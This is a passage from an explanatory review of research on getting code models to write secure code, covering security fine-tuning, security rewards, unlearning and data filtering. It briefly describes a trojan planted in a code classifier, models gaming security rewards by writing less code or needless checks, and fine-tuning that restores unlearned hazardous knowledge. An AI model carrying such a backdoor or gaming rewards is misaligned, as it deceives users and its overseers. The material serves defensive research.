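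SVEN's results carried over better, especially to the first four types. One of those, CWE-119, is a general category of memory errors that includes two of the types SVEN was trained on, so it was hardly new. But SVEN also helped with hard-coded passwords and unsafe deserialisation, which aren't closely related to any type in its training data. In one task, though, the secure share fell by 20 points.

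Security fine-tuning in the SafeCoder study only slightly reduced the models' ability to write working code. All six models lost between 1 and 3 points on HumanEval, but they did about as well as before on a second set of programming problems. Both sets are separate from the security tasks, though, where the researchers discarded programs that didn't compile and never tested whether the rest worked correctly.

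### Learning from pairs

Because real fixes are scarce, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) generated their own examples in *PROSEC*. A language model lists situations in which a given weakness tends to arise and works one of them into an ordinary programming task. For instance, the task of finding the first non-repeating letter in a string becomes the task of building a web page that does this and also displays the visitor's text. If the page doesn't clean the text first, a visitor can make it run code in someone else's browser (CWE-79).

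The model being trained then writes solutions, a static analyser picks out the flawed ones, and the same model repairs them once it is told what is wrong. These repairs are further evidence that the model often has the skill to write secure code but doesn't use it. The new tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as an ordinary instruction set, in which only about 0.7% of tasks led to a flaw.

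Each flawed program and its repair form a pair for preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. A typical loss for a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the secure program becomes more probable relative to the flawed one.

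Suppose the two programs have 100 tokens each and differ in three. The tokens before the first difference cancel out because they have the same context, but the shared tokens after it don't, because they follow different code. The model can therefore reduce the loss by making the rest of the flawed program less likely, while barely changing how likely it is to make the risky choice. Localized Preference Optimization, a method from 2025, avoids this by applying a mask like SafeCoder's to both programs, so only the security-related tokens count. A separate term protects the quality of the rest of the code.

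ProSec deals with side effects through its training data instead. A model trained only on security pairs might start cleaning text for web display even in a program that only prints to the command line. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs for ordinary tasks, in which the preferred answer is the normal code and the rejected one contains an unnecessary security fix.

Xu and colleagues report that models trained on ProSec's data were 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's, with no loss of general coding ability. These differences are relative, so they don't measure how much of the code was secure. Both the selection of the training pairs and the security benchmark relied on static analysis. ProSec can generate tasks for any weakness type that an analyser can detect, so it could cover many more types than SafeCoder. Broader coverage would reduce the need for training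 to carry over to new types, but it isn't evidence that training does carry over.

### Security as a reward

Reinforcement learning with tests alone gives a model no reason to prefer the safe lookup if both versions pass. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, add a security score to the reward:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{func}} + \beta R_{\text{sec}}$$

Let $F_p$ and $F_s$ be the average functional rewards of the pasted and safe lookups, and $S_p$ and $S_s$ their average security scores. The slope from the previous section then becomes

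$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = q(1-q)\big[\alpha(F_p - F_s) + \beta(S_p - S_s)\big]$$

Suppose the safe form passes its tests 5 percentage points less often than the pasted form, and the analyser catches the pasted form 80% of the time. Training favours the safe form as long as $0.8\beta > 0.05\alpha$, so $\beta$ can be as small as a fifteenth of $\alpha$. But if the analyser can't detect the flaw, as with the invoice page that lacks a permission check, the security term is zero and training favours the pasted form again because it passes its tests more often.

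SecureCodeRL's results don't show whether this works in practice. Bandit found no security flaws in the small evaluation, which used competition-style problems that rarely involve security.

A model can also earn a security reward by writing less code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) presents SecCoderX, which tries to prevent this by comparing each new program with the one the model wrote for the same prompt before security training. Large deletions lower the reward, but moderate additions don't, because most security fixes add code. The model earns a high security reward only if it also keeps the structure of its earlier program, and it loses reward for secure code that is too short to be usable. This approach needs no functional tests, but it rewards similarity to the old program even if that program didn't work, and it could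 penalize a fix that requires a different design.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) applies the idea behind SafeCoder's mask to reinforcement learning. A second model, the teacher, marks the tokens that implement a safe practice, and each of them earns a fixed reward. Unlike a single score for the whole program, these rewards identify which parts of a long program were good. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, the program also receives a penalty based on their number and severity. The model might, however, learn to add needless checks to increase its reward.

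### Small adjustments to models that write C

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, tested how much a small adjustment to a model can improve the C code it writes. They applied automatic rewriting rules to 37,540 C files with seven groups of weakness, including memory errors and unclosed files. About 34,000 of the files were clean afterward. They used these to train four models by prefix tuning, as in SVEN, and by prompt tuning, which adds learned vectors only at the model's input. Both methods adjust less than 1% of the parameters.

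Each model then wrote programs for 68 prompts designed to bring out vulnerabilities. The shares in the second half of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Compiled with no flaw found (of 68) | | | Flawless share of compiled programs | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Before | Prompt | Prefix | Before | Prompt | Prefix |
| CodeGen 16B | 22 | 25 | 21 | 56% | 64% | 58% |
| CodeGen 6B | 10 | 27 | 18 | 48% | 71% | 51% |
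| StarCoder2 7B | 19 | 26 | 43 | 54% | 87% | 80% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 20 | 36 | 36 | 63% | 69% | 71% |

Much of the improvement came from the models writing code that compiled more often. StarCoder2 3B, for example, wrote 36 flawless programs after training, up from 20, but the flawless share of its compiled programs rose only from 63% to about 70%. StarCoder2 7B improved substantially by both measures. CodeGen 16B, the largest model, improved least, perhaps because 34,000 examples were too few for it or the settings didn't suit it.

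Chae and colleagues didn't test whether the programs did what the prompts asked, so some of the programs without memory errors may have avoided them by leaving out the difficult part of the task.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

These experiments used fairly small open models. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, also fine-tuned commercial ones. They gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ten risky tasks in each of four programming languages. In the best prompting method, each model first wrote its own instructions for secure coding.

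| Average for the four models | Best prompting method | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in weaknesses, weighted by severity | 59% | 80% |
| Reduction in programs with any weakness | 45% | 65% |

Fine-tuning had a large advantage in this comparison because its training data, 54 examples per language, consisted of safe solutions to the same ten tasks as the test. The result shows that a commercial model can learn safe solutions from very few examples. It doesn't show how well fine-tuning works on new tasks or new types of weakness, where a general instruction to write secure code might well do better.

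Another prompting method showed the model an insecure program and told it not to write code like that. This helped least, and in JavaScript it slightly increased the average number of programs with a weakness. This is consistent with models copying flaws from their context even when the prompt labels the code as insecure.

Fine-tuning removed every SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation flaw, but it was much less effective against unchecked input (CWE-20). Both fine-tuning and prompting also introduced new weaknesses in some programs, most often more unchecked input. Many of these appeared in code the model had added to clean or check the input.

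Some of these new weaknesses may be false alarms. One of the paper's Java examples safely passes an email address to the database as a separate parameter, but the analysis still marks that line as CWE-20 because outside data reaches another component. If the analyser treats safe queries this way, a model that replaces a query with input pasted into it with a safe one can remove one flag and add another. The severity-weighted figures reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

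Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also ran functional tests written by another language model. Most of the revised programs passed about as often as the originals, but there were exceptions. The DeepSeek model's pass rate in Go fell from 67% to 48% when it wrote its own security instructions.

### Stricter tests of the older methods

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, re-examined SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec using Python tasks with tests that check both whether a program works and whether it is secure. PromSec repeatedly repairs a program and rewrites the prompt until a static analyser finds no more flaws, without training the model that writes the code.

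| Share of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL found no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passed all the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Ran but failed a test | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Did not run properly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No program produced | 21% | 27% | 0% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the paper's main finding, that static analysers overstate security by 7 to 21 times. But the first row measures only security, while the second also requires the program to work, so most of the gap may come from broken programs rather than vulnerabilities that CodeQL missed.

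Tessa and colleagues conclude that the security methods damage the code's function, but their data can't establish this for SVEN and SafeCoder because they didn't run the same tests on the models without security training. The underlying models are old and weak. CodeGen 2.7B solved only 14% of HumanEval without SVEN. SVEN and SafeCoder each lowered scores on that benchmark by only a point or two.

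The evidence against PromSec is stronger, since it was built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a more capable model. When asked for a function that creates a private encryption key, it produced a script that created a sound key but left out the function. The analysers flagged nothing, but any program that called the function would fail.

The researchers also reworded the comments in the prompts while leaving the programming tasks unchanged. In the worst case, SVEN's secure share on the original security measures fell from 93.7% to about 81%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. Both drops came from comments that reversed the security advice, so the models may partly have been following instructions. A more informal wording lowered SVEN's share by about 9 points and SafeCoder's by 3.

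Rewording therefore weakened the protection but did not undo it. Even the worst results are well above the 59% and 67% that the same models scored without security training in the original studies, although nobody measured how the untrained models respond to the reworded prompts. He and Vechev had also tested changes of wording, and SVEN's code stayed 100% secure. But they varied only one task, which involved SQL injection, a vulnerability that SVEN had been trained to avoid and almost always did.

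The results look worse when a program must also pass every test:

| Passed all the tests | Original prompts | Reversed advice | Informal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

This drop comes mostly from SafeCoder failing to produce a program, which is a serious fault in a coding assistant but a different one from writing vulnerable code. With the informal wording, it produced a program in only 46% of cases, down from 73%. CodeQL passed 82% of those programs, down from 88%.

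The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 3 to 17%, for secure and working code under reworded prompts. That range comes from a combined score that is supposed to count only programs that pass the analysers, a review by GPT-4o and all the tests. The score therefore can't exceed the share of programs that pass the tests alone, yet it does for every method and wording. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it almost exactly matches the result of GPT-4o's review, so the test results above are probably more reliable.

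It is still unclear whether newer methods would hold up better, because the re-examination didn't include ProSec, Localized Preference Optimization or any method based on reinforcement learning. DeepGuard scored 80.7% for secure and working code, but it was tested on different tasks and its security was measured with a static analyser, so the score isn't directly comparable. It does suggest that old base models are a large part of why SVEN and SafeCoder scored so low. A fair test would give the same reworded prompts to models trained with the newer methods and to their base models, then attack the resulting programs.

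## Can learned flaws be unlearned?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Security fine-tuning mainly teaches a model safe ways to write code, while unlearning tries to remove the influence of flawed code. Several methods can stop small models from reproducing a known piece of code while leaving most of their other abilities intact. There is much less evidence that these methods can remove an insecure coding habit. In experiments on ordinary text, the unlearned content often came back.

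### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means deleting the unwanted data (the forget set) and training a new model on everything else (the retain set). One way to reduce the retraining is to split the corpus into parts and train a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion affects only one sub-model. This works poorly when there are many deletions, as *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) points out. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's weights and aims to produce a model close to the retrained one. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that this takes about 0.001 days on one A100 processor, compared with 900 to 1,800 days for retraining.

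Even exact unlearning may leave a flaw in place. Suppose 30 of the 100 database lookups in a corpus paste the visitor's name into the query, and a developer deletes one of those 30 and retrains. The share of pasted lookups falls only from 30% to 29.3%, so the retrained model would write them about as often. Retraining might not remove a particular bug either, since StarCoder2 and similar models wrote many bugs that their corpus didn't seem to contain.

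In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) set the more practical goal of making the model's output as different as possible from the unwanted code, whether or not that code was in the original corpus. They judge a method by forget quality (how completely the model has lost the unwanted code) and model utility (how well it still does everything else).

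### Why gradient ascent damages a model

Ordinary training changes the weights to make an example more likely. Gradient ascent does the reverse. For a prompt $x$ and unwanted code $y$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the unwanted code. A logarithm has no lower limit, so this training never reaches a natural end. If the lookup's pasted form has probability $q$ and log-odds $s$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $1-q$. That is 0.7 when the model pastes 30% of the time and 0.97 when it pastes 3% of the time, so the push gets stronger as the flaw disappears. SafeCoder's penalty on vulnerable tokens has a slope of $q$ and fades away instead.

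Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Let $r$ be the probability of the unwanted code under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \log(1 + r^{\beta})$$

and the strength of its push is proportional to $r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. Jiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Take a snippet of 100 tokens. Once each token has become 20% less likely, $r$ is $0.8^{100}$ and the push has dropped to about a fifth of its initial strength. Once each token is half as likely as before, almost nothing is left of it.

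Neither loss worked well on code. Jiang and colleagues used these two methods and two others to make CodeLlama-7B forget 100 files from The Stack. Forget quality reached about 90%, but the models' scores on ordinary programming problems fell by more than 60%. Some models refused to write code, some repeated line breaks or other common tokens, and some wrote programs with broken syntax. The researchers think code is easy to disrupt because it has strict rules. Forgetting a whole file also means lowering the probability of every bracket, colon and indent in it, which other programs need too.

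The experiment probably exaggerates the damage. The four methods trained the model only on the files to be forgotten, with no ordinary code to maintain its other abilities, and the researchers chose each learning rate for forget quality alone. When Chu and colleagues used gradient ascent on 32 samples, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 29% of its HumanEval performance, which is bad but much less than 60%.

A simple remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. This is called gradient difference, and its loss is

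$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set})$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss. Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, tested gradient ascent alone, gradient difference and a third variant on three code models with 7 billion parameters. The models had to forget the personal details of 500 fictional people. On average, direct leaks fell by more than half and the models kept about 91% of their coding performance. The remaining leaks changed in kind, however. After unlearning, the models more often revealed details that the prompt hadn't asked for.

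### How PROD redistributes probability

Jiang and colleagues' own method, PROD, gives the training a definite end point. The AI conference AAAI published it in 2026. For each token of the unwanted code, it works as follows:

1. Record the probabilities that the original model gives to every possible next token.
2. Set the probability of the unwanted token to zero and scale up the others so that they add up to one again.
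3. Sort the remaining tokens from most to least likely, keep the smallest group that reaches a total of 0.8, and drop the rest. This removes unlikely tokens that step 2 has made more likely.
4. Scale up the surviving tokens again, and train the model to match the result.

The loss in the last step is the cross-entropy between the target $p_T$ and the model's current probabilities $p$, added up over the tokens $t$ of the unwanted code and all possible tokens $w$:

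$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PROD}} = -\sum_t \sum_w p_T(w) \log p(w)$$

It is lowest when $p$ equals $p_T$, so it stops pushing the model once $p$ reaches the target. The target always comes from the original model. Recomputing it during training tended to make the output collapse into the most common token.

Suppose that at one point in a program, the original model gives an unsafe token a probability of 0.5, a safe one 0.4 and some other token 0.1.

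| Token | Original | Unsafe token removed | After the 0.8 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The safe token reaches 0.8 by itself, so the model learns to write it every time. But PROD only removes the token it is given and doesn't check whether the others are safe. In Python, a programmer can paste a name into a query with a plus sign or a formatted string, and both allow SQL injection. If the token with probability 0.4 starts a formatted string, PROD trains the model to write that token every time. The chance of a flaw at this point then rises from 90% to 100%, even though the model has completely forgotten the original snippet.

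PROD also suppresses tokens that have nothing to do with the flaw. After `db.execute`, a model may give an opening bracket a probability of 0.99. If the bracket is part of the unwanted code, PROD builds its target from the tokens that share the other 0.01, none of which is likely to be valid code. SafeCoder avoids this by comparing each flawed program with a repaired one, but PROD has no repaired version. Suppressing unrelated tokens may partly explain why utility fell most in the task with the longest code to forget.

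### What PROD's insecure-code test measured

For their test on insecure code, Jiang and colleagues used 1,916 samples from CyberSecEval, a collection of unsafe code from open-source projects. The samples cover 50 CWE types in eight programming languages. After unlearning, CodeLlama-7B received the code before each flaw and generated a continuation.

The researchers compared the methods by Pareto dominance ratio, the share of competitors that a method dominates. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both forget quality and utility and better on at least one. With five methods and one comparison per pair, every ratio would be a multiple of a quarter. The published ratios aren't, so they probably average over model versions saved during training.

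| Task | Model first trained on the forget set | PROD | Next best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted files | Yes | 0.418 | 0.153 |
| Insecure code | Yes | 0.704 | 0.245 |
| Deprecated functions | No | 0.580 | 0.516 |

PROD clearly did better than the other four methods on insecure code, but a dominance ratio doesn't measure how much insecure code the model still writes. A method could beat all the others and still leave most flaws in place.

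For copyrighted and insecure code, the researchers first trained the model on the forget set for ten rounds, mixed with about nine times as much other code, to make sure it had memorised the samples. In those two tasks, PROD therefore removed something the model had just learned rather than a habit from pretraining. In the one task without this extra training, PROD was only slightly ahead of NPO.

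The forget quality score for insecure code also gives equal weight to two different things, the share of completions that pass a static analyser and how far their wording differs from the original code. If a model's completions passed the analyser 60% of the time both before and after unlearning, but their similarity to the original code fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its forget quality would rise from 0.35 to 0.75 with no improvement in security. The test prompts came from the samples the model had to forget, so even a large rise in the pass rate wouldn't show that the model writes safer code in new programs.

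Jiang and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten code by prompting the model with the beginning of it. PROD's output had a similarity of only about 0.05 to the original, while all the other methods scored above 0.3. They excluded models that had lost more than 40% of their coding performance, so PROD didn't get this result by breaking the model. The test shows that PROD can remove a known text fairly thoroughly, which would help with a memorised bug. But it used the copyrighted files, so it gives little evidence of whether PROD can remove a habit spread over thousands of programs.

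### Removing secrets and exact copies

Passwords and access keys are easier targets for unlearning than flaws because they have clear boundaries. Chu and colleagues searched 5.3 million Python files with a tool that recognises secrets by their pattern, and found sensitive data such as email addresses or keys in about 18% of the files. They then collected 10,000 samples memorised by each of five code models, 50,000 in total.

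CodeEraser applies gradient ascent only to the secret. It trains the model normally on the surrounding code, and a further loss term keeps the model's predictions on other code close to the original ones. In the line `password = "ABC"`, it would make the model less likely to produce `ABC` while preserving its ability to predict the rest.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Secret tokens predicted correctly | HumanEval, first attempt |
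|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 61.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 40.7% |
| CodeEraser | 8.5% | 61.7% |

CodeEraser reduced memorisation by 94% on a combined measure that also counts longer matches, with essentially no loss of coding ability. Chu and colleagues considered a secret forgotten once the model predicted it no better than code it had never seen, which for this model meant getting 41% of tokens right. That threshold seems lenient because it comes from ordinary programming problems, which are far easier to guess than a random key, but CodeEraser brought the model well below it.

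These results come from unlearning 32 samples at a time. In a separate test on the smaller CodeParrot model, coding ability held up with 128 samples but declined noticeably with 256 or more. Unlearning the nearly 20,000 files with known vulnerabilities in the smaller version of The Stack v2 would take a method that works on a much larger scale. CodeEraser also needs specific tokens to make less likely, so it can't target a missing check, like the one on the invoice page.

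A newer method doesn't change the weights at all. In *UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), software watches the activations in one layer of the model while it writes. One learned direction, $w$, is used to recognise activations that resemble those produced by the unwanted code. When the match is strong enough, the software changes the activation $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \kappa\, a(h)\, v$$

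where $a(h)$ is the strength of the match, $\kappa$ is a fixed number, and $v$ is a second direction, chosen because moving along it makes the unwanted tokens less likely. Using separate directions helps because the features that identify a piece of code aren't necessarily the ones that cause the model to write it.

Shan and colleagues tested UNBIND on two 7-billion-parameter models that they had trained on the code to be forgotten. Before unlearning, repeated attempts got the models to copy at least 50 tokens exactly from 188 to 262 of 300 programs, depending on the model and the data. After unlearning, this worked for at most two programs, and the models solved at most two fewer problems on an extended version of HumanEval. UNBIND beat 14 other methods, including PROD and CodeEraser, on a combined score of forgetting and utility. But the code is still in the weights, and anyone who has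 them can run the model without the extra step, just as they can leave out SVEN's prefix. The study also measured only how much the models copied and did not test whether the code they wrote was secure.

### Trojans and deprecated functions

Kazemi and colleagues tried to unlearn a trojan, another name for a backdoor. Their model, CodeBERT, classifies code as secure or insecure rather than writing it. To plant the trojan, they inserted code that never runs into 2% of the training samples, which taught the model to call insecure code secure whenever it contained such code. Before unlearning, the trigger worked 87% of the time.

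| Remedy | Accuracy on clean code | Trigger still works |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the planted samples | 62.0% | 4.6% |
| Further training on clean samples | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Gradient ascent on the planted samples | 46.2% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent, stopped early | 57.1% | 39.0% |

Gradient ascent removed the trojan completely, but left the model less accurate than random guessing at classifying code as secure or insecure. It had probably learned to label nearly everything insecure, in which case no trigger could make it output "secure". Kazemi and colleagues' own method, which adds a penalty for changing weights that matter for clean code, did hardly better, with an accuracy of 46% to 48% after full training. Stopping early preserved most of the accuracy but also left much of the trojan in place. Only retraining solved the problem, and in this experiment the researchers knew exactly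 which samples to leave out.

Deprecated functions are a closer match for an insecure habit because models pick them up from old code during pretraining, and nobody has to plant them. A library's developers advise against using these functions, usually because newer ones replace them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 145 of them from eight Python libraries and tested eight unlearning methods, including PROD, on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. To test behavior the models already showed, it kept a prompt only if the original model wrote the deprecated function at least once in five attempts, which left more than 7,000 cases.

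Liu and colleagues argue that unlearning suits this problem because a program can be continued in many ways. In one example, the model had to check whether an object was close to its goal. Of its five completions, one used the deprecated function `torch.norm`, one used the official replacement, and three measured closeness in other ways. Pushing the model towards the replacement could suppress those other options. For insecure code, leaving the model free to choose is also a risk, because some of the other options may be unsafe.

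Gradient difference gave the best overall balance of the eight methods, suppressing the deprecated functions effectively with comparatively little harm to other code. Gradient ascent without a retain set also suppressed the functions but disrupted more of the models' other behaviour, while NPO did less harm but suppressed the functions less. PROD may therefore have led in Jiang and colleagues' experiments partly because none of the methods it was compared with trained on a retain set.

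Functions that were deprecated after a model's training data ended were considerably harder to forget. This may be because that data had many examples of the old function and few or none of its replacement. If so, insecure coding patterns should be hardest to unlearn where nearly all public code is unsafe.

Some insecure habits, unlike badly built queries, also depend on a single name, such as MD5 or `eval`. The same methods might work on these habits, though they would suppress harmless uses of those names too.

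### How forgotten content comes back

People who download an open model often fine-tune it on their own data, and this can undo the unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested several methods for making a 7-billion-parameter model forget hazardous biology and reported that none withstood further training, with nearly all of the lost knowledge returning within 200 steps. The paper's new method held up best when the further training used Wikipedia text, but harmless biology papers still brought the knowledge back. Developers who keep control of the weights can save the unlearning update and reapply it after each round of fine-tuning, but this doesn't help once others have the weights.

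Sometimes the training data for such tests includes the forgotten content. In *BLADE* (2026), for example, two recent methods performed worse after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forget set again. This is weak evidence that the content was still there, since a model that had never seen it could also learn it. A better test splits the forget set in two after unlearning, trains the model on one half and checks whether the other half returns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% in tests of this kind. If the model recovers content that was not in the retraining data, that knowledge must have survived in the weights, as the old skills did under Jain and colleagues' wrappers.

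Whether fine-tuning restores what a model has unlearned may depend more on the form of the new data than on its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model forget the names of fictional authors, then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions with the same wording about different authors. When they had used 50 steps of gradient ascent to make the model forget, the other facts brought back none of the names, even with long training, while the similarly worded questions brought them back after a few updates.

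Yoon and colleagues measure similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

The similarly worded questions scored 0.45 on average, and the facts about the same authors 0.23. Code is often much more uniform. The pasted and safe versions of the database lookup differ by only ten edits in 61 characters, a similarity of 0.84. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own database code might therefore bring back the pasted version, but its safe queries would also train the model to choose the safe token at the critical point. Yoon and colleagues worked with text, so their experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Their remedy is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. This made the forgotten names much less likely to return and also reduced the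 damage to other abilities.

Forgotten content can also return without any training. Developers often reduce a model's memory use by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this with news articles and the Harry Potter books. When the unlearning method also protected the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

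The cause is that unlearning usually changes the weights very little, in order to protect the rest of the model. With $N$ bits, the rounding formula is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}(w/\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1 and unlearning changes another from 0.30 to 0.29. With 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 0.125 and both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.0078 and they stay distinct. *QUAIL* (2026) also explains that a change much smaller than the step usually leaves the weight in the same rounding interval. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model is almost the same as a compressed copy of the original model.

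Larger weight changes survive rounding better, but Zhang and colleagues found that they can also harm the model's other abilities. Newer methods seem to have made progress. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of the unlearned material after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for word-for-word recall of the news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100 after 4-bit rounding, and recall of the books stayed below 1. Developers can therefore test for recovery after quantisation and perhaps avoid it, but protecting against later fine-tuning looks harder.

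### When developers find only some of the flawed code

All of these methods need a list of what to forget. In privacy cases, the people who want their data removed supply the list, but developers have to find flawed code themselves and will certainly miss some. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) use the term corrective unlearning for removing the effect of all the bad data when only a fraction $\alpha$ of it is known.

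Retraining is no longer the ideal solution in this case, because the bad examples that nobody found stay in the data. How much this matters depends on how the model learned the flaw. If a model simply matches the share $q$ of unsafe lookups in its corpus, retraining without the known ones reduces that share to

$$q' = \frac{q(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha q}$$

If 30% of lookups are unsafe, finding and removing a tenth of the unsafe ones lowers their share to 27.8%. Removing half lowers it to 17.6%, and removing 80% lowers it to 7.9%.

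Goel and colleagues retrained image classifiers without the bad images they had identified, and saw gradual improvement in one experiment and abrupt improvement in another. In the first, they swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. Retraining helped more as they identified a larger share of the mislabeled images. In the second, they planted a small trigger in 1% of the images, and retraining did nothing until they had identified at least 80% of those. The trigger images left in the data, a few hundred at most, were enough to keep the trigger working.

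One approximate method removed the trigger when only 10% of the planted images had been identified. It finds weights that matter far more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. Removing the trigger this way lowered overall accuracy by about nine percentage points on one of the two main datasets and three on the other. The method had no effect on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where the model stores each effect. A few weights were up to 800 times as important for the planted images as for the others, while no weight stood out nearly as much for the swapped labels.

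If language models work similarly, a memorised bug may be like the trigger, with its effect concentrated in a few weights. An insecure habit seems more like the swapped labels, because a model learns it from many ordinary examples and probably uses the same weights to write sound code. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used images and deliberately corrupted data.

Developers might find more of the responsible examples by working backwards from the model's mistakes. *Delta-Influence* (2024) estimates how much each training example contributed to a wrong output, and can start from a single affected test case. Retraining without the examples it identified removed several kinds of planted behaviour. Such a search could trace a planted flaw or a memorised bug to a short list of files, but it would probably trace the pasted lookup to thousands of projects, each with a tiny influence.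 The developer would still need enough safe lookups to replace the unsafe ones.

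## Can flaws be kept from being learned in the first place?

Before training a model, developers who have identified flawed code can remove it, replace it with a fixed version, or keep it but label it as flawed. Each of these can make the model write fewer flaws of the kinds that developers know how to find, but none helps with flaws that nobody has detected.

### Removing, replacing and labelling

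This example reuses the 100 database lookups, 30 of which paste the visitor's name into the query. It assumes that a static analyser finds 24 of the 30 and raises no false alarms. The last column also assumes that the model writes the flaw as often as it appears in its training data.

| Treatment of the 24 | Lookups in the corpus | Pasted | How often the model pastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30% |
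| Remove | 76 | 6 | 7.9% |
| Replace | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Label as flawed | 100 | 30 | 7.9% when asked for good code |

Replacing flawed code works slightly better than removing it, because each detected flaw becomes another safe example. Labelling gives the same result as removal for this one choice, because the six lookups that the analyser missed are labelled "good". With labelling, the model still learns from everything else in the flawed files, but it also learns to write the flaw, and will do so every time someone asks for code with the "flawed" label.

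Filtering training data takes little computing power. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, leaving the rest for a small classifier to check. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Running a static analyser on code should also take little computation, but removing flawed programs discards the sound code in them too. The security fixes used to train SafeCoder changed only about 9% of a program's tokens, so deleting the whole program would discard about ten times as much code as necessary.

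Filtering individual tokens avoids much of this waste. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed that knowledge less than filtering whole documents. In one version, the model could still read the medical words but wasn't trained to predict them. For the lookup, this method would let a model read a pasted query without learning to write one.

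Flawed code can be replaced only if a fixed version exists. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose searching for newer versions of each file, which can be done automatically across a whole corpus. They would probably apply every update, not only those that look like fixes, because commit messages don't reliably identify fixes. They accept that some updates will introduce new bugs, and that a newer version may itself be out of date, so the process has to be repeated. The method can't help with files that nobody has ever changed. Nobody has yet trained a model on the updated corpus to see whether it writes better code.

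Xue and colleagues showed in an experiment that a language model can write a replacement where no human fix exists, but some of the model's rewrites broke working programs.

### Flaws that no single function contains

Here is the invoice page as two Python functions:

```python
def load_invoice(number):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (number,))

def show_invoice(request):
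    return render(load_invoice(request.args["number"]))
```

The query is safe from SQL injection, and both functions do what their names suggest. Whether the page is vulnerable depends on whether code elsewhere checks that the visitor owns the invoice before `show_invoice` runs. Without that check, anyone can read any invoice.

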